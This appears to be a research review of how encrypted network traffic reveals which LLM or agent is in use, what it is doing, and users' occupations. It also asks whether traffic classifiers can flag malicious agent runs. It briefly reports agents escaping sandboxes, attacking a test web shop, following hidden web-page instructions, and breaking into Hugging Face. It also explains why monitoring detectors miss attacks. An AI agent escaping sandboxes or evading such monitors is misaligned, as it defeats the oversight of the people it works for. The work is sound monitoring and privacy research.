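| What the classifier infers | Abstract | Main experiments | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models is answering | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of 6 categories the prompt belongs to | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of 10 kinds of task a team is doing | up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% | 10% |

Pouryousef and colleagues don't explain the differences. They also report 2,838 team runs in the abstract and introduction but 3,970 in the description of their method. The larger number fits the design, which allowed for at most 4,500 runs. The abstract may describe an earlier version of the data, and the figures from the main experiments are safer to use.

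Bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, carried most of the signal that identified the model. Burst statistics alone gave 94.2 per cent accuracy. The classifier could even distinguish between two models built on Qwen3-14B, one of which had extra training in science. Accuracy was still 92.2 per cent with 20 models to choose from instead of ten.

Part of this may have little to do with the models themselves. The size of the smallest burst hardly varied within a model, and it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suspect the cause is streaming or metadata records that differ between models, so they call the result a fingerprint of the deployed system, which seems right. Common streaming formats repeat the model's name in every message, so the length of the name could produce such a pattern. The fingerprint also changes easily. When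 the researchers added instructions around the prompts, accuracy fell from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent.

Prompts that ask for a summary include the text to be summarised, so they are much longer than the others. The size of the upload alone was enough to reach 51.7 per cent in classifying prompts by category. The 67.4 per cent result excludes upload size by using only the response traffic. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, perhaps because both produce long, step-by-step answers.

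The same shortcut may have helped with the team tasks. The ten kinds of task included analysing contracts, answering medical exam questions and repairing databases, and a contract is longer than an exam question. The most informative feature was the size of the agents' uploads. Without size information, accuracy fell to 54.0 per cent for teams whose members all communicated with each other and 58.7 per cent for teams with a central planner. Both figures are still more than five times the rate of guessing, so the rhythm of the work also reveals something about the task.

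An observer can work from the traffic of a single agent, which gave 66.5 per cent accuracy in teams without a planner and 78 per cent in teams with one. The classifier depended more on how the team was organised than on seeing the whole team. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on one type of team and tested it on the other, accuracy dropped from 83 to 52 per cent.

The test conditions favored the observer. The tests were closed-world and used small models (about 3 to 15 billion parameters) on the researchers' own server. The 60,000 sessions used only 60 different prompts, or ten per category, which is very few to represent the range of requests about mathematics or code. All the agents used one 3-billion-parameter model on the same machine, so the team traffic never crossed a real network.

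### What shows of the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek's R1 streams this reasoning to the user ahead of the answer, while OpenAI's o1-mini keeps it on the server and sends only the answer.

Streamed reasoning leaks in the same way as other streamed text. Tests by McDonald and Bar Or provide indirect evidence for this. One of their classifiers used only the first 255 messages of each response. For R1, which sent one token per message, these would mostly have been reasoning, and the classifier still scored over 98 per cent. An observer can probably tell what such a model is reasoning about, at least when looking for one known subject.

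The wording is much harder to recover. Weiss and colleagues got at least nine in ten words of an answer's first segment right in 32 per cent of cases. Over the first five segments this fell to 2 per cent, and over the first 20 to zero. Reasoning about a hard problem can run to hundreds of sentences, and it has fewer of the stock phrases that made openings easy to guess. Neither Weiss and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried their methods on reasoning.

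If the provider hides the reasoning, the observer sees a pause between the request and the start of the answer. Its length is roughly

pause ≈ q + p + n / v

where *q* is the time the request waits in a queue, *p* is the time the model needs to read it, *n* is the number of hidden tokens and *v* is the number of tokens the model writes per second. Suppose the pause lasts 40 seconds, queueing and reading take 2 seconds, and the model writes 50 tokens per second. It has then written about 1,900 tokens that never reached the network. The observer can estimate *v* from the answer that follows, but can only guess at *q*, which depends on how busy the service is. A provider that runs web searches on its own servers adds the time for those as well.

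Some services don't just pause while the model reasons, but also send data from that reasoning. Codex, for example, receives an encrypted reasoning block whose size may indicate how much the model wrote, although none of these researchers measured this.

The existing results can't show how much privacy a provider gains by hiding the reasoning. McDonald and Bar Or tested both R1 and o1-mini but didn't compare them on this point. R1 leaked more, with an AUPRC of at least 99.4 per cent against 98.9 for o1-mini. At 50 per cent recall, the projected precision was 100 per cent for R1 and 10.5 per cent for o1-mini, but a single false alarm would explain that gap. The two models also differ in size, training and serving software. A fair test would use one model and stream its reasoning in only half of the sessions.

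An observer who knew the exact number of tokens would still learn little about the model's reasoning. Suppose the agent looking up when a bridge opened finds different opening dates on two websites. The observer sees the two downloads, a pause of 40 seconds and a short answer. The model may have spent that time comparing the sources, or chosen the first date immediately and then checked the user's formatting instructions. Both would produce the same pause, and if the two dates are equally long, the answers would be the same size too.

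## How tool calls shape encrypted traffic

Tool calls usually change an agent's traffic more than reasoning does. When a chatbot answers without tools, an observer sees a short upload and then a fairly steady stream back. An agent with tools may pause partway through an answer while a search runs, open a connection to a new server, or send back an image thousands of times larger than a sentence.

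Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built the AgentPrint classifier to exploit these differences. They attribute the differences to two properties of agents. The output can take many forms, such as text, code, files and images, and the work proceeds in steps that each take a characteristic time. McDonald and Bar Or could recognise a topic from a text-only chatbot's traffic, so Zhang, Deng and colleagues understate the leak when they write that such traffic reveals little beyond the length and frequency of conversations. Tools still add to the leak, and what they add depends on which computer runs them.

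### Where the tool runs

Anthropic's *How tool use works* groups tools by where they run. Server-side tools, which include web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's computers. The agent's own software runs client-side tools, such as shell commands, file editing and any tool a developer has written, usually on the user's machine. OpenAI and Mistral AI likewise distinguish their built-in tools from functions in the developer's own code.

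With client-side tools, the agent sends the results back in a new model call. With server-side tools, the provider runs the whole loop internally, so one request can trigger several searches before the final answer arrives. The table compares the two arrangements for the bridge question, which takes one search and one web page.

| | Tools on the provider's servers | Tools on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
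| Model calls | 1 | 3 |
| Other connections from the machine | none | search service and website |
| Size of the web page | may affect the size of the answer | visible in the download |
| Address the website sees | the provider's | the user's |

The provider's servers contact the website, so the user's network never carries that traffic, though it may carry indirect traces of it. Anthropic's answers include a record of what each server-side tool did and returned, so long search results should make an answer larger. If the model reaches the limit on its internal loop, the answer stops early and the agent's software has to send the conversation again, which an observer would see as a second upload.

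You can't tell where a tool runs from its name. Anthropic's API has a web_fetch tool that runs on Anthropic's servers, but in the runs that Li and colleagues recorded, Claude Code's WebFetch tool downloaded pages directly to the machine running the agent. In Claude Desktop, where a search runs depends on how a company has set up the app. Anthropic says that Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry run the search inside the model call, but that a company can instead add a search tool that runs in the desktop app.

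Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, compared the requests a website receives from coding agents and chat assistants. Nine agents and six assistants each received the same prompt three times, asking for the documentation at a test site's address. The assistants' requests appeared to come from their providers' servers, and most named the product in the User-Agent header. Most coding agents named only a general-purpose program or library there, such as axios for Claude Code.

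The coding agents also fetched the documentation in different ways. Claude Code made one request. Cursor made two, because it checked the address before downloading the page. Junie made three, reading several pages in sequence, and Cline made four while looking for a machine-readable description of the site's API. These counts were the same in all three trials. An on-path observer near the user can't read such requests but might be able to count them. The test site was simple and open to everyone, so the counts could differ on a site with a login or anti-bot defences.

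Client-side tools can account for a large part of an agent's traffic. In Li and colleagues' question-answering runs, communication with the model made up only 58.6 per cent of the traffic. The researchers also trained eight classifiers to sort runs into five broad kinds of work, using only the traffic outside the model calls. The classifiers were right 39 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for always guessing the most common kind. Given only the model calls, they did ten percentage points better on average. So when the provider runs the tools and an observer can't see the tools' connections, the observer may still see the more informative part of the traffic.

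### Six patterns

Zhang, Deng and colleagues studied GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can customise with their own instructions, files and tools. OpenAI's servers run all of a GPT's tools. An observer near the user sees the browser's traffic with OpenAI and anything else the browser loads. The researchers plotted the traffic of six conversations as examples.

| What the GPT does | What the observer sees |
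|---|---|
| Searches the web for scientific papers and summarises them | One burst during the search and another during the summary |
| Draws a diagram using a slow outside service | Text describing the layout, a long silence, then several requests from the browser after the conversation |
| Searches the literature using a fast outside service | Brief activity, a long stream of text almost immediately afterwards, then several requests from the browser |
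| Writes Python code and runs it remotely | A long exchange in several stages |
| Generates an image | Text describing the image, a wait, then a large burst as the image arrives |
| Answers in text only | A fairly even flow |

Traffic for the diagram and the image both begins with text followed by a wait, so an observer has to look at the end to tell them apart. The two outside services differ mainly in speed. If the literature service responded slowly, its traffic might look more like the diagram's, and a model that reasons for a long time could produce a similar silence without using any tool. The researchers knew what each GPT was doing when they described these patterns, but an observer wouldn't.

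### Recognising behaviours and agents

To test whether a classifier could recognise such patterns, Zhang, Deng and colleagues selected 50 popular GPTs that used special tools. Together, these GPTs received two-thirds of visits to the top 500 in August 2024. Scripted browsers sent each GPT prompts from a set of 150 written for it, and a program recorded the traffic. This produced 7,311 traces, with no prompt used twice for the same GPT.

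AgentPrint cuts each trace into 1,800 time windows of equal length. For each window *j* and each direction *d* (in or out), it computes two numbers:

N_d(j) = the number of packets travelling in direction *d* during window *j*

B_d(j) = the total size of those packets in bytes

If the browser receives packets of 190, 187 and 1,400 bytes in one window, the incoming packet count N is 3 and the incoming byte total B is 1,777. Using both numbers helps because a hundred small packets of streamed text have the same N as a hundred full packets of image data, but a much smaller B. A neural network learns from the 7,200 numbers in each trace.

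The researchers first trained the classifier to recognise five behaviours: calling an outside service, analysing a document, generating an image, giving the user a link, and answering in plain text. It was right 94.1 per cent of the time. Its macro F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.924 in the main text but 0.889 in the appendix, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers left web browsing, one of the most common things agents do, out of the five behaviours because it often occurred with the others. The link category also depends partly on the user, since the observer sees a new connection only if someone opens the link. The scripted browser opened one about half the time. This may be why many of the errors involved links, with 17 traces confused between links and plain text and 11 links mistaken for calls to an outside service.

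AgentPrint then had to identify which of the 50 GPTs had produced each trace. In the closed-world test, its macro F1 was 0.866 and its accuracy was 86.7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. The open-world test included traces from 166 other GPTs, which AgentPrint also had to flag as coming from outside the 50.

| Traffic used | Closed-world macro F1 | Open-world macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
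| Only the connection to OpenAI | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| Everything the browser sent and received | 0.866 | 0.848 |

When AgentPrint used all the browser's traffic, its median F1 across the 50 GPTs was above 0.85 in the closed-world test and above 0.80 in the open-world test. GPTs that used an unusual outside service, ran code or generated images were the easiest to recognise. AgentPrint often confused general-purpose GPTs that answered in plain text.

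The small drop in the open-world test gives an observer only limited reassurance, because the test included only 428 traces from other GPTs, and more than 755,000 GPTs existed by October 2024. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on 428 traces, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 70 in every 10,000 conversations with unfamiliar GPTs.

### What the prompts were designed to do

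Canale and Soulis cite AgentPrint among the evidence that agent behaviour is "in principle, learnable from the network". How the researchers wrote their prompts is a good reason to keep the qualifier "in principle".

The researchers wanted each conversation to trigger the GPT's main function, so they first asked each GPT to describe what it could do, imagine situations where someone would need it and write the requests a user might make. They then refined these prompts using the GPT's public description and their own trial conversations. For example, a GPT called Diagram listed six types of diagram it could draw, and they had it write prompts for each. The prompts for Tattoo GPT specified the theme, style, placement, size and colour it needed. The researchers discarded text-only answers of fewer than 500 characters.

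Real users don't always use an agent for its intended purpose. Zhang, Deng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an email-writing agent a question about health. The agent answers from its underlying model without using its email tools, so its traffic looks like any chatbot's. If 40 per cent of real conversations were like this and AgentPrint could do little more than guess at them, its accuracy would fall from about 87 per cent to just over 50. The researchers didn't measure the real proportion, so the 87 per cent figure applies to people who use an agent as intended.

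In other respects they made the test harder. They varied prompt length and gave similar GPTs identical prompts, so that upload size wouldn't identify the GPT. They also preferred conversations with one prompt and one reply, because longer ones reveal more.

*TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agent workloads, found an average of more than nine user requests per session and about 11 tool calls per request, or roughly a hundred tool calls per session. A session that long gives a classifier more data, but an observer would first have to divide the session into separate tasks. AgentPrint avoids this problem by assuming that the user talks to one agent at a time and that the observer can tell when the conversation starts.

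The scripted browsers are another reason for caution. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Song, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) reports that website classifiers trained on scripted browsing perform poorly on real people's traffic to highly interactive sites, because people's behavior varies more. The effect may be smaller for GPTs, since typing a question and waiting leaves less room for variation than exploring a website.

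### From agents to occupations

Someone who often uses a medical research agent is more likely to be a doctor than a machinist. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they often use, without training on data about anyone's actual job.

1. A language model judges which work activities each GPT could help with. The activities come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that covers 923 occupations.
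2. The method uses 12 groups of occupations with similar activities, such as managers, teachers and medical workers.
3. It compares the GPT's activities with those of each occupation. The similarity is twice the number of shared activities divided by the sum of the two totals. If a GPT supports 30 activities, an occupation has 20 and they share 10, the similarity is 20/50, or 0.4. From these values the method calculates how strongly the GPT points to each group, compared with other GPTs and other groups.
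4. It ranks the user's GPTs from most to least used and calculates a score for each group *c*:

score(c) = Σ α(1 − α)^(i−1) × R(aᵢ, c)

Here aᵢ is the user's *i*-th most used GPT and R(aᵢ, c) is how strongly it points to group *c*. The value of α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. If α is 0.5, the most used GPT has a weight of 0.5, the next 0.25 and the third 0.125.

The researchers counted an inference as correct if the right group was among the three with the highest scores. This is top-3 accuracy, and random guessing among 12 groups would give 25 per cent. (The results list only 11 groups, which would make it 27.)

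| Users | Top-3 accuracy | Always naming the three largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users in 551 occupations | 73.9% | 52% |
| 5,538 simulated users in all 923 occupations | 58.9% | not reported |
| 49 real participants | 69.1% | 67% |

The 551 occupations are those where language models could help with a large share of the work. Adding the other occupations lowered the score mainly because they included many machinists and operators, whom the method placed correctly less than 10 per cent of the time.

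Random guessing is a weak comparison because the groups differ so much in size. Of the 49 participants, 33 were managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers. Always guessing those three groups, without looking at anyone's choice of GPTs, would have been right for 67 per cent of participants, so the method did better by about one person. Its first guesses are better evidence, because they were right for 46.3 per cent of participants, compared with 26.5 per cent for always guessing "manager". People's choice of agents seems to reveal something about their work, but it is hard to say how much from 49 participants.

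The test with simulated users has a different weakness, because it partly measures whether language models agree about which tools suit which jobs. One language model imagined a working day for each occupation, another chose the five GPTs that would help most, and a language model had also matched the GPTs to work activities. The researchers reduced the overlap between these steps by withholding O\*NET's lists of tasks and activities from the models that created the users.

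Neither test used traffic from the people whose occupations it inferred. The real participants ranked the five GPTs they would use most at work from a list of 55. The researchers then added random errors to the rankings, at a rate based on AgentPrint's score of 0.866. A real observer would have to identify the GPTs from traffic over a longer period and separate one person's conversations from everyone else's on the same connection.

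Some occupations were much easier to infer than others. For medical workers, the first guess was right for 83 per cent of the simulated users in the 551 occupations and 90 per cent of the six real participants. In both tests, the first guess was always wrong for people in legal services.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues also used a language model to estimate what using each of 12,432 GPTs would suggest about a person's other traits, based on the GPT's name and description. By its estimates, 80 per cent would give at least a broad indication of occupation, while only 456 would indicate anything about health and 110 about political views. Using a GPT about treatment for one type of cancer might still reveal far more about a person than using a diagram tool, but an observer would need to recognise that rarely used GPT among hundreds of thousands of others. AgentPrint was trained to recognise only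 50 of the most popular.

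## Telling harmful work from harmless work

A company's security team may care more about whether an agent is doing harm than about which agent a colleague uses. Li and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to detect this from traffic. Their dataset, ANT (Agent Network Traffic), pairs recorded packets with logs of what each agent was doing. Researchers can use it to test how well a classifier can infer actions from packets, and the purpose of the work from actions.

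### How the researchers built ANT

ANT contains 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, which fall into five scenarios. Li and colleagues kept 209 of the runs for testing.

| Scenario | Examples of tasks | Runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data work | Fixing bugs, analysing data | 516 | 35 |
| General questions | Finding facts on the web | 1,014 | 72 |
| Scientific evidence | Checking claims against papers | 853 | 60 |
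| Operating applications | Shopping, booking trains | 315 | 22 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | Three tasks described below | 416 | 20 |

The 17 ordinary tasks come from public benchmarks. In the first misuse task, the agent writes code for attack techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. In the second, it tries to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. In the third, it attacks OWASP Juice Shop, a web shop that its developers filled with security holes for training.

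The researchers ran Claude Code with three different models, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Qwen Code with Qwen3.6-Plus. Each run had its own virtual network to keep its packets separate from those of other runs. They recorded the packets and, separately, a log of the model calls and tool calls, then split each packet trace wherever the log showed a new step. A DeepSeek model read the log and described each step in a few words, such as "SQL injection", which means slipping database commands into a website's input. The researchers sorted the resulting 3,295 different descriptions into 47 groups by meaning.

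The 13 classifiers in the test used packet headers, sizes, directions and times, not the logs. IP addresses and other identifying fields were masked. Without masking, a classifier can memorise which address goes with which label. *SoK* (2025), a study of encrypted-traffic classifiers, also tested YaTC, one of the 13. YaTC's average accuracy fell from 90 to 62 per cent when the researchers hid this kind of data.

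### From steps to kinds of work

The eight classifiers tested on single steps put only 36 to 46 per cent of the steps in the right group. Searches are so common that a program that always answered "search" would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

The ten most common groups made up 72 per cent of the steps but at least 91 per cent of each classifier's correct answers, so no classifier got more than about 15 per cent of the remaining steps right. None of the ten is a type of attack. The steps that would interest a security team most were rare. The test included 50 SQL injections, eight attempts to probe a sandbox and two attempts to bypass a restriction.

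Some of the errors may come from the labels. If the boundaries between the labeled groups are partly arbitrary, a classifier can't be expected to find them in the traffic. Li and colleagues report a silhouette score of about 0.16 for their 47 groups, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the results agreed only moderately.

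Whole runs were easier to classify. The 13 classifiers put 43 to 73 per cent of runs in the right scenario, compared with 34 per cent for always answering "general questions". They had most trouble separating general questions from scientific evidence. Across all their answers, they mistook 35 per cent of the scientific runs for general ones and 23 per cent of the general runs for scientific ones. In both scenarios the agent searches, reads and writes an answer, and they differ mainly in subject.

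Better classifiers could probably do more with the same traffic. The scientific runs had 37 per cent more packets than the general ones, and their connections lasted 60 per cent longer on average, but the existing methods made little use of this. Eight of the classifiers even did better, by an average of 5.6 percentage points, with the model calls alone than with the full traffic, which includes those calls.

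Even a complete list of an agent's steps would be an imperfect guide to the kind of work it was doing. Li and colleagues used the logs to calculate how the mix of steps varies across runs. About 35 per cent of the variation was between scenarios, 23 per cent between tasks in the same scenario and 42 per cent between runs of the same task. Agents seem to do the same task in quite different ways, though some of the 42 per cent is chance variation because the runs are short. The order of the steps also contains information about the scenario.

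### Thirteen detectors and twenty malicious runs

To test for harmfulness, Li and colleagues labelled every run of the three misuse tasks malicious and every other run benign. All 13 methods classified more than 90 per cent of the test runs correctly, but a program that always answered "benign" would do so too, because 189 of the 209 test runs were benign. The table converts the published rates into counts for eight of the methods.

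| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs found (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC and NetMamba | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Var-CNN | 94.3% | 8 or 9 | 0 or 1 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

The seven methods above Deep Fingerprinting in the table each missed more than half of the malicious runs. Tik-Tok, the most accurate of the 13 methods, made four mistakes.

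The results by task explain much of the difference. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer detected nearly all the web attacks but no malicious code writing or sandbox escapes. Each detected five or six of the 20 malicious runs, so about six of those runs must have been web attacks. Their recall of 25 to 30 per cent therefore mostly reflects the share of web attacks among the malicious runs.

Much of a web attack happens over the network. The agent scans the site and tries one input after another, and these requests leave a distinctive pattern. When an agent writes malicious code, the harm lies in the content of the code, which traffic encryption hides. For example, a program that encrypts a folder as a backup and one that encrypts it for ransom may take the same number of model calls to write and be about the same length.

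That makes Deep Fingerprinting's result more surprising. Even if it caught all the web attacks, it must also have caught about 11 of the other 14 malicious runs. Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM also did fairly well on all three tasks. Li and colleagues think the traffic of these runs differed from normal coding mainly in repeated attempts to get past security, extra model calls and changes of strategy. This is plausible, but the classifier would then be detecting agents that keep failing and trying again. An agent that repeatedly hits a permissions error on a harmless job might produce much the same traffic.

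How the methods combine evidence may also matter. The five weaker methods other than AWF and Var-CNN classify each network flow separately and then combine the results. NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer do this by majority vote. The misuse runs averaged about 130 flows each, so a few suspicious flows would be outvoted. Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok process the run as one long sequence, which lets them detect repetition.

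### Familiar tasks and familiar machines

Li and colleagues randomly split the runs of each task between training and testing. A classifier tested on a sandbox escape had already been trained on many others, perhaps even one with the same prompt, because the 3,114 runs used only 659 different task instances. The test therefore measures how well a classifier recognises more examples of three known kinds of misuse, but not how well it would recognise a fourth kind.

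*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much this can matter, using records of tool calls instead of packets. The agents in the main dataset called their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They worked undisturbed in 605 sessions, and in another 3,797 an attacker tampered with a tool's inputs, its outputs, or both. Zavrak trained one set of detectors on metadata (the tool's name, the length of its response and a code number computed from its inputs) and another set only on content (the text of the inputs and responses).

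The scores below are AUROC values. An AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | Same tasks in training and test | New tasks in test |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Detectors that used metadata seemed to work mostly because they recognised the tasks. Zavrak's attackers mainly changed the content of calls and left the choice of tools alone, so the attacks had little effect on the metadata. A web attack like those in ANT would change the metadata more, but an on-path observer can't see even the tool names, which Zavrak's detectors could.

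A classifier can also rely on recognising machines from its training data. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, retested YaTC and NetMamba on two older traffic datasets, ensuring that no machine opened connections in both the training and test data. On ordinary application traffic, YaTC's macro F1 fell from 78 to 23 per cent and NetMamba's from 73 to 24. On a dataset used for malware detection, both fell from about 99 to 75.

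ANT's traffic comes from two cloud servers, so its training and test runs share machines. Its masking of identifying fields should limit how much this raises accuracy. In another experiment with different classifiers, Yu and colleagues found that using the same source addresses in training and testing raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points when the classifier could see identifying fields, but by only about 8 when it couldn't. Nobody has repeated ANT's malicious-run test with new tasks or new machines. That would be the most useful next experiment, and testing on new tasks would need no new data, because researchers could train on two of the misuse tasks and test on the third.

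### One malicious run in a thousand

About one in ten of ANT's test runs was malicious. In an ordinary company the share is presumably far smaller, which changes what an alarm means. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out the problem for older security software using Bayes' theorem:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

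Here I stands for an intrusion, ¬I for a harmless event and A for an alarm. P(I) is the base rate, P(A|I) is the recall and P(I|A) is the precision. P(A|¬I) is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm.

Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.011. If a company's agents complete 100,000 runs and one in 1,000 is malicious, at those rates it would catch about 85 of the 100 malicious runs and wrongly flag about 1,100 harmless ones.

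1. There are 100 malicious runs, and the classifier flags 85 of them.
2. There are 99,900 harmless runs, and it flags 0.011 of those, which is about 1,099.
3. Of the 1,184 alarms, 85 are real, so the precision is about 7 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Malicious runs | Real alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
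| 1 in 10 | 8,500 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 850 | 1,089 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 1,099 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 or 9 | 1,100 | 0.8% |

The 7 per cent figure is very uncertain because the false-positive rate is based on two errors in 189 runs. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 3.8 per cent. If recall stays at 0.85, that puts precision between 2 and 40 per cent. The methods with no false alarms aren't necessarily better, since a method with a true false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent could still produce none in 189 runs.

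For half of the alarms to be real at this base rate, the classifier could flag only about one in 1,200 harmless runs. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,500 harmless test runs with no false alarms. ANT contains 2,698 harmless runs in total, including those used for training.

Even when a detector can read the content, most of its alarms can still be false if attacks are rare. Zavrak's best detector by AUROC, which read everything that went into and out of the tools, found 93 per cent of the attacked sessions but also flagged 7 per cent of the normal ones. If one session in 1,000 were attacked, only about 1.3 per cent of its alarms would be real.

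Whether 7 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. The classifier would cut the number of runs to check from 100,000 to about 1,200 and still catch most of the malicious ones, which saves a lot of time if each check takes a minute. But it would be a very poor basis for blocking an agent automatically or accusing an employee. Staff may also stop checking the alarms. Axelsson concluded from research on operators of power stations and other industrial plants that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

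The number of alarms also depends on whether the classifier judges individual flows or whole runs. *BARS* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms, gives the example of a network with 10 million harmless flows a day, where a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means 100,000 false alerts. An agent run in ANT has about 89 flows on average, so a detector that judged each flow would have many more chances to be wrong than one that judged whole runs.

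### The task, the user's intention and the agent's motive

ANT's label "malicious" describes a task. People could easily think it describes the person who set the task or the agent, but any one of the three can be malicious when the others are not.

A harmful task, such as breaking into a shop's customer database, is one that would do damage if carried out. The user's intention is what the person wants to achieve. A thief and a security tester working for the shop could give an agent the same instructions. The agent's motive is whatever leads the model to choose an action. An agent might attack the shop because its user asked it to, because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so, or because it was told to find a price and took a reckless shortcut. In the last two cases, the user may have intended no harm.

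Li and colleagues tested only whether traffic reveals the harmful task. They took their labels from the list of tasks, although they write of models struggling to recover "complex risk intent". The people behind all 416 misuse runs had the same harmless intention of collecting research data. The researchers also left out runs in which the model only refused, so the results don't show whether an observer could spot a harmful request that the agent turned down.

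Pouryousef and colleagues studied a similar question using single prompts. Using only the response traffic, their classifier found 71 per cent of the adversarial requests, and 66 per cent of the responses it flagged were to adversarial requests. But one in six prompts was adversarial, and if only one in 1,000 were, the 66 per cent would drop to about 1 per cent. The classifier detects how models respond to a certain type of request, and a safety researcher who sends such a request gets the same type of response as a criminal.

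In Zavrak's attacks, a third party tampers with the tools while the user and the agent work normally. The attacks show that a harmful change can leave little visible trace. One of the detectors that read the content found 87 per cent of the attacked sessions when the attacker changed both the inputs and the outputs of tools, but 37 per cent when the attacker changed only the inputs, for example by swapping one file path for another.

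No traffic study has tested whether an observer can infer a user's intention or an agent's motive. Testing for intention would require people with different aims to give their agents the same tasks. If they also typed the same words, no classifier could distinguish their aims using a single run. An observer would need outside facts, such as whether a shop had hired the person testing it. Testing for motive would require runs in which the same agent took the same actions for different reasons. Investigators have looked for motives in transcripts of what agents wrote, as they did after agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026.

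### Auditing without reading the content

Li and colleagues present their work as a way to supervise agents without reading what employees write. They cite Microsoft's reports that 58 per cent of surveyed organisations worry about unapproved use of generative AI and 57 per cent have seen more security incidents involving AI. Since agents encrypt their communications, a company that wants to monitor them can either decrypt the traffic, which exposes everything in it, including private questions, or analyse the metadata. Using metadata seems much less intrusive, and it also covers machines where the company has installed no monitoring software.

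Canale and Soulis object that inferring topics from traffic comes close to reading the content, which a tool for supervising AI use should leave alone. They also point out that the result can't be attributed to a particular program or user, so in an office where many people share a connection, the security team would have to work out whose agent set off the alarm.

False alarms weaken the privacy argument further, because someone has to check each one, most obviously by reading the agent's log. In the example above, the security team would open the logs of about 13 harmless runs for every malicious one it found. Those logs may contain employees' questions, files and search results. The company would still read far less than if it decrypted everything, but it could no longer say that it audits agents without looking at private content.

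People with no right to supervise anyone can also use the same classifiers. Tik-Tok and Deep Fingerprinting, the two methods that made the fewest mistakes, began as attacks on web users' privacy.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues warn that an eavesdropper could use the same kind of inference against users. An internet provider or a government could train a classifier to look for agents that help with a banned subject, just as easily as a company could train one to look for web attacks.

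Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use such methods to infer people's private activities, but argue that researchers have to study the methods to understand the exposure and develop defences. That is a good reason to publish the dataset, but it doesn't settle who should be allowed to use the classifiers or on whom. An employer that manages its own machines can often get better evidence from the agents' logs, and ANT's own step labels came from logs of this kind. Traffic analysis adds most for observers who can't get the logs, including security teams dealing with unapproved agents and outsiders who watch users without their consent.

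## Agents that run their model locally

When the model runs on the user's own machine, every kind of observer sees less. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio load an open-weight model and make it available to other software through a local port, which works like a network address inside the computer. Canale and Soulis note that this produces no external traffic. The agent goes through the same loop as before, but its prompts, streamed answers and increasingly long uploads never reach the network.

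Tool calls can still create network traffic when the model runs locally. A search query has to reach a search service, and a web page has to come from the server that holds it. What an outsider sees therefore depends on both the agent's tools and where its model runs.

| Arrangement | What an internet provider sees | What the company's network team sees | Who can read the model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
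| Model on the laptop, with web tools | Connections to search services and websites | The same | The laptop's owner |
| Model on a server in the office | Connections to search services and websites | These and the encrypted model calls | Whoever runs the server |
| Model on the laptop, no connection | Nothing | Nothing | The laptop's owner |

### A local model with web tools

If a local agent looks up when the bridge opened, an on-path observer sees a connection to a search service, a gap, and a connection to a website. The gap still shows roughly how long the model worked between the two steps. But no streamed answer crosses the network, so the observer can't estimate the model's speed and convert that time into an amount of text. A gap of 40 seconds could mean 3,200 tokens on a fast machine or 400 on a slow one.

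An observer loses useful information when the model calls don't cross the network. Li and colleagues' classifiers did about ten percentage points worse with the other traffic than with the model calls alone. But those tests masked the addresses, which may be the most revealing part of a local agent's traffic.

In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested how much an observer could learn from the network traffic of locally run research agents, which read many websites to write a report. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the USENIX Security conference accepted a revised version for 2026. According to the abstract, these agents visit 70 to 140 domains per request. The lower figure fits GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that averaged 65 to 78 domains per question. The higher figure seems to come from another agent,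 AutoGen, whose records also included advertisers and trackers.

The attack needs no specially trained classifier.

1. The researchers gave the agent a question from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search engines, and recorded which domains it visited and in what order.
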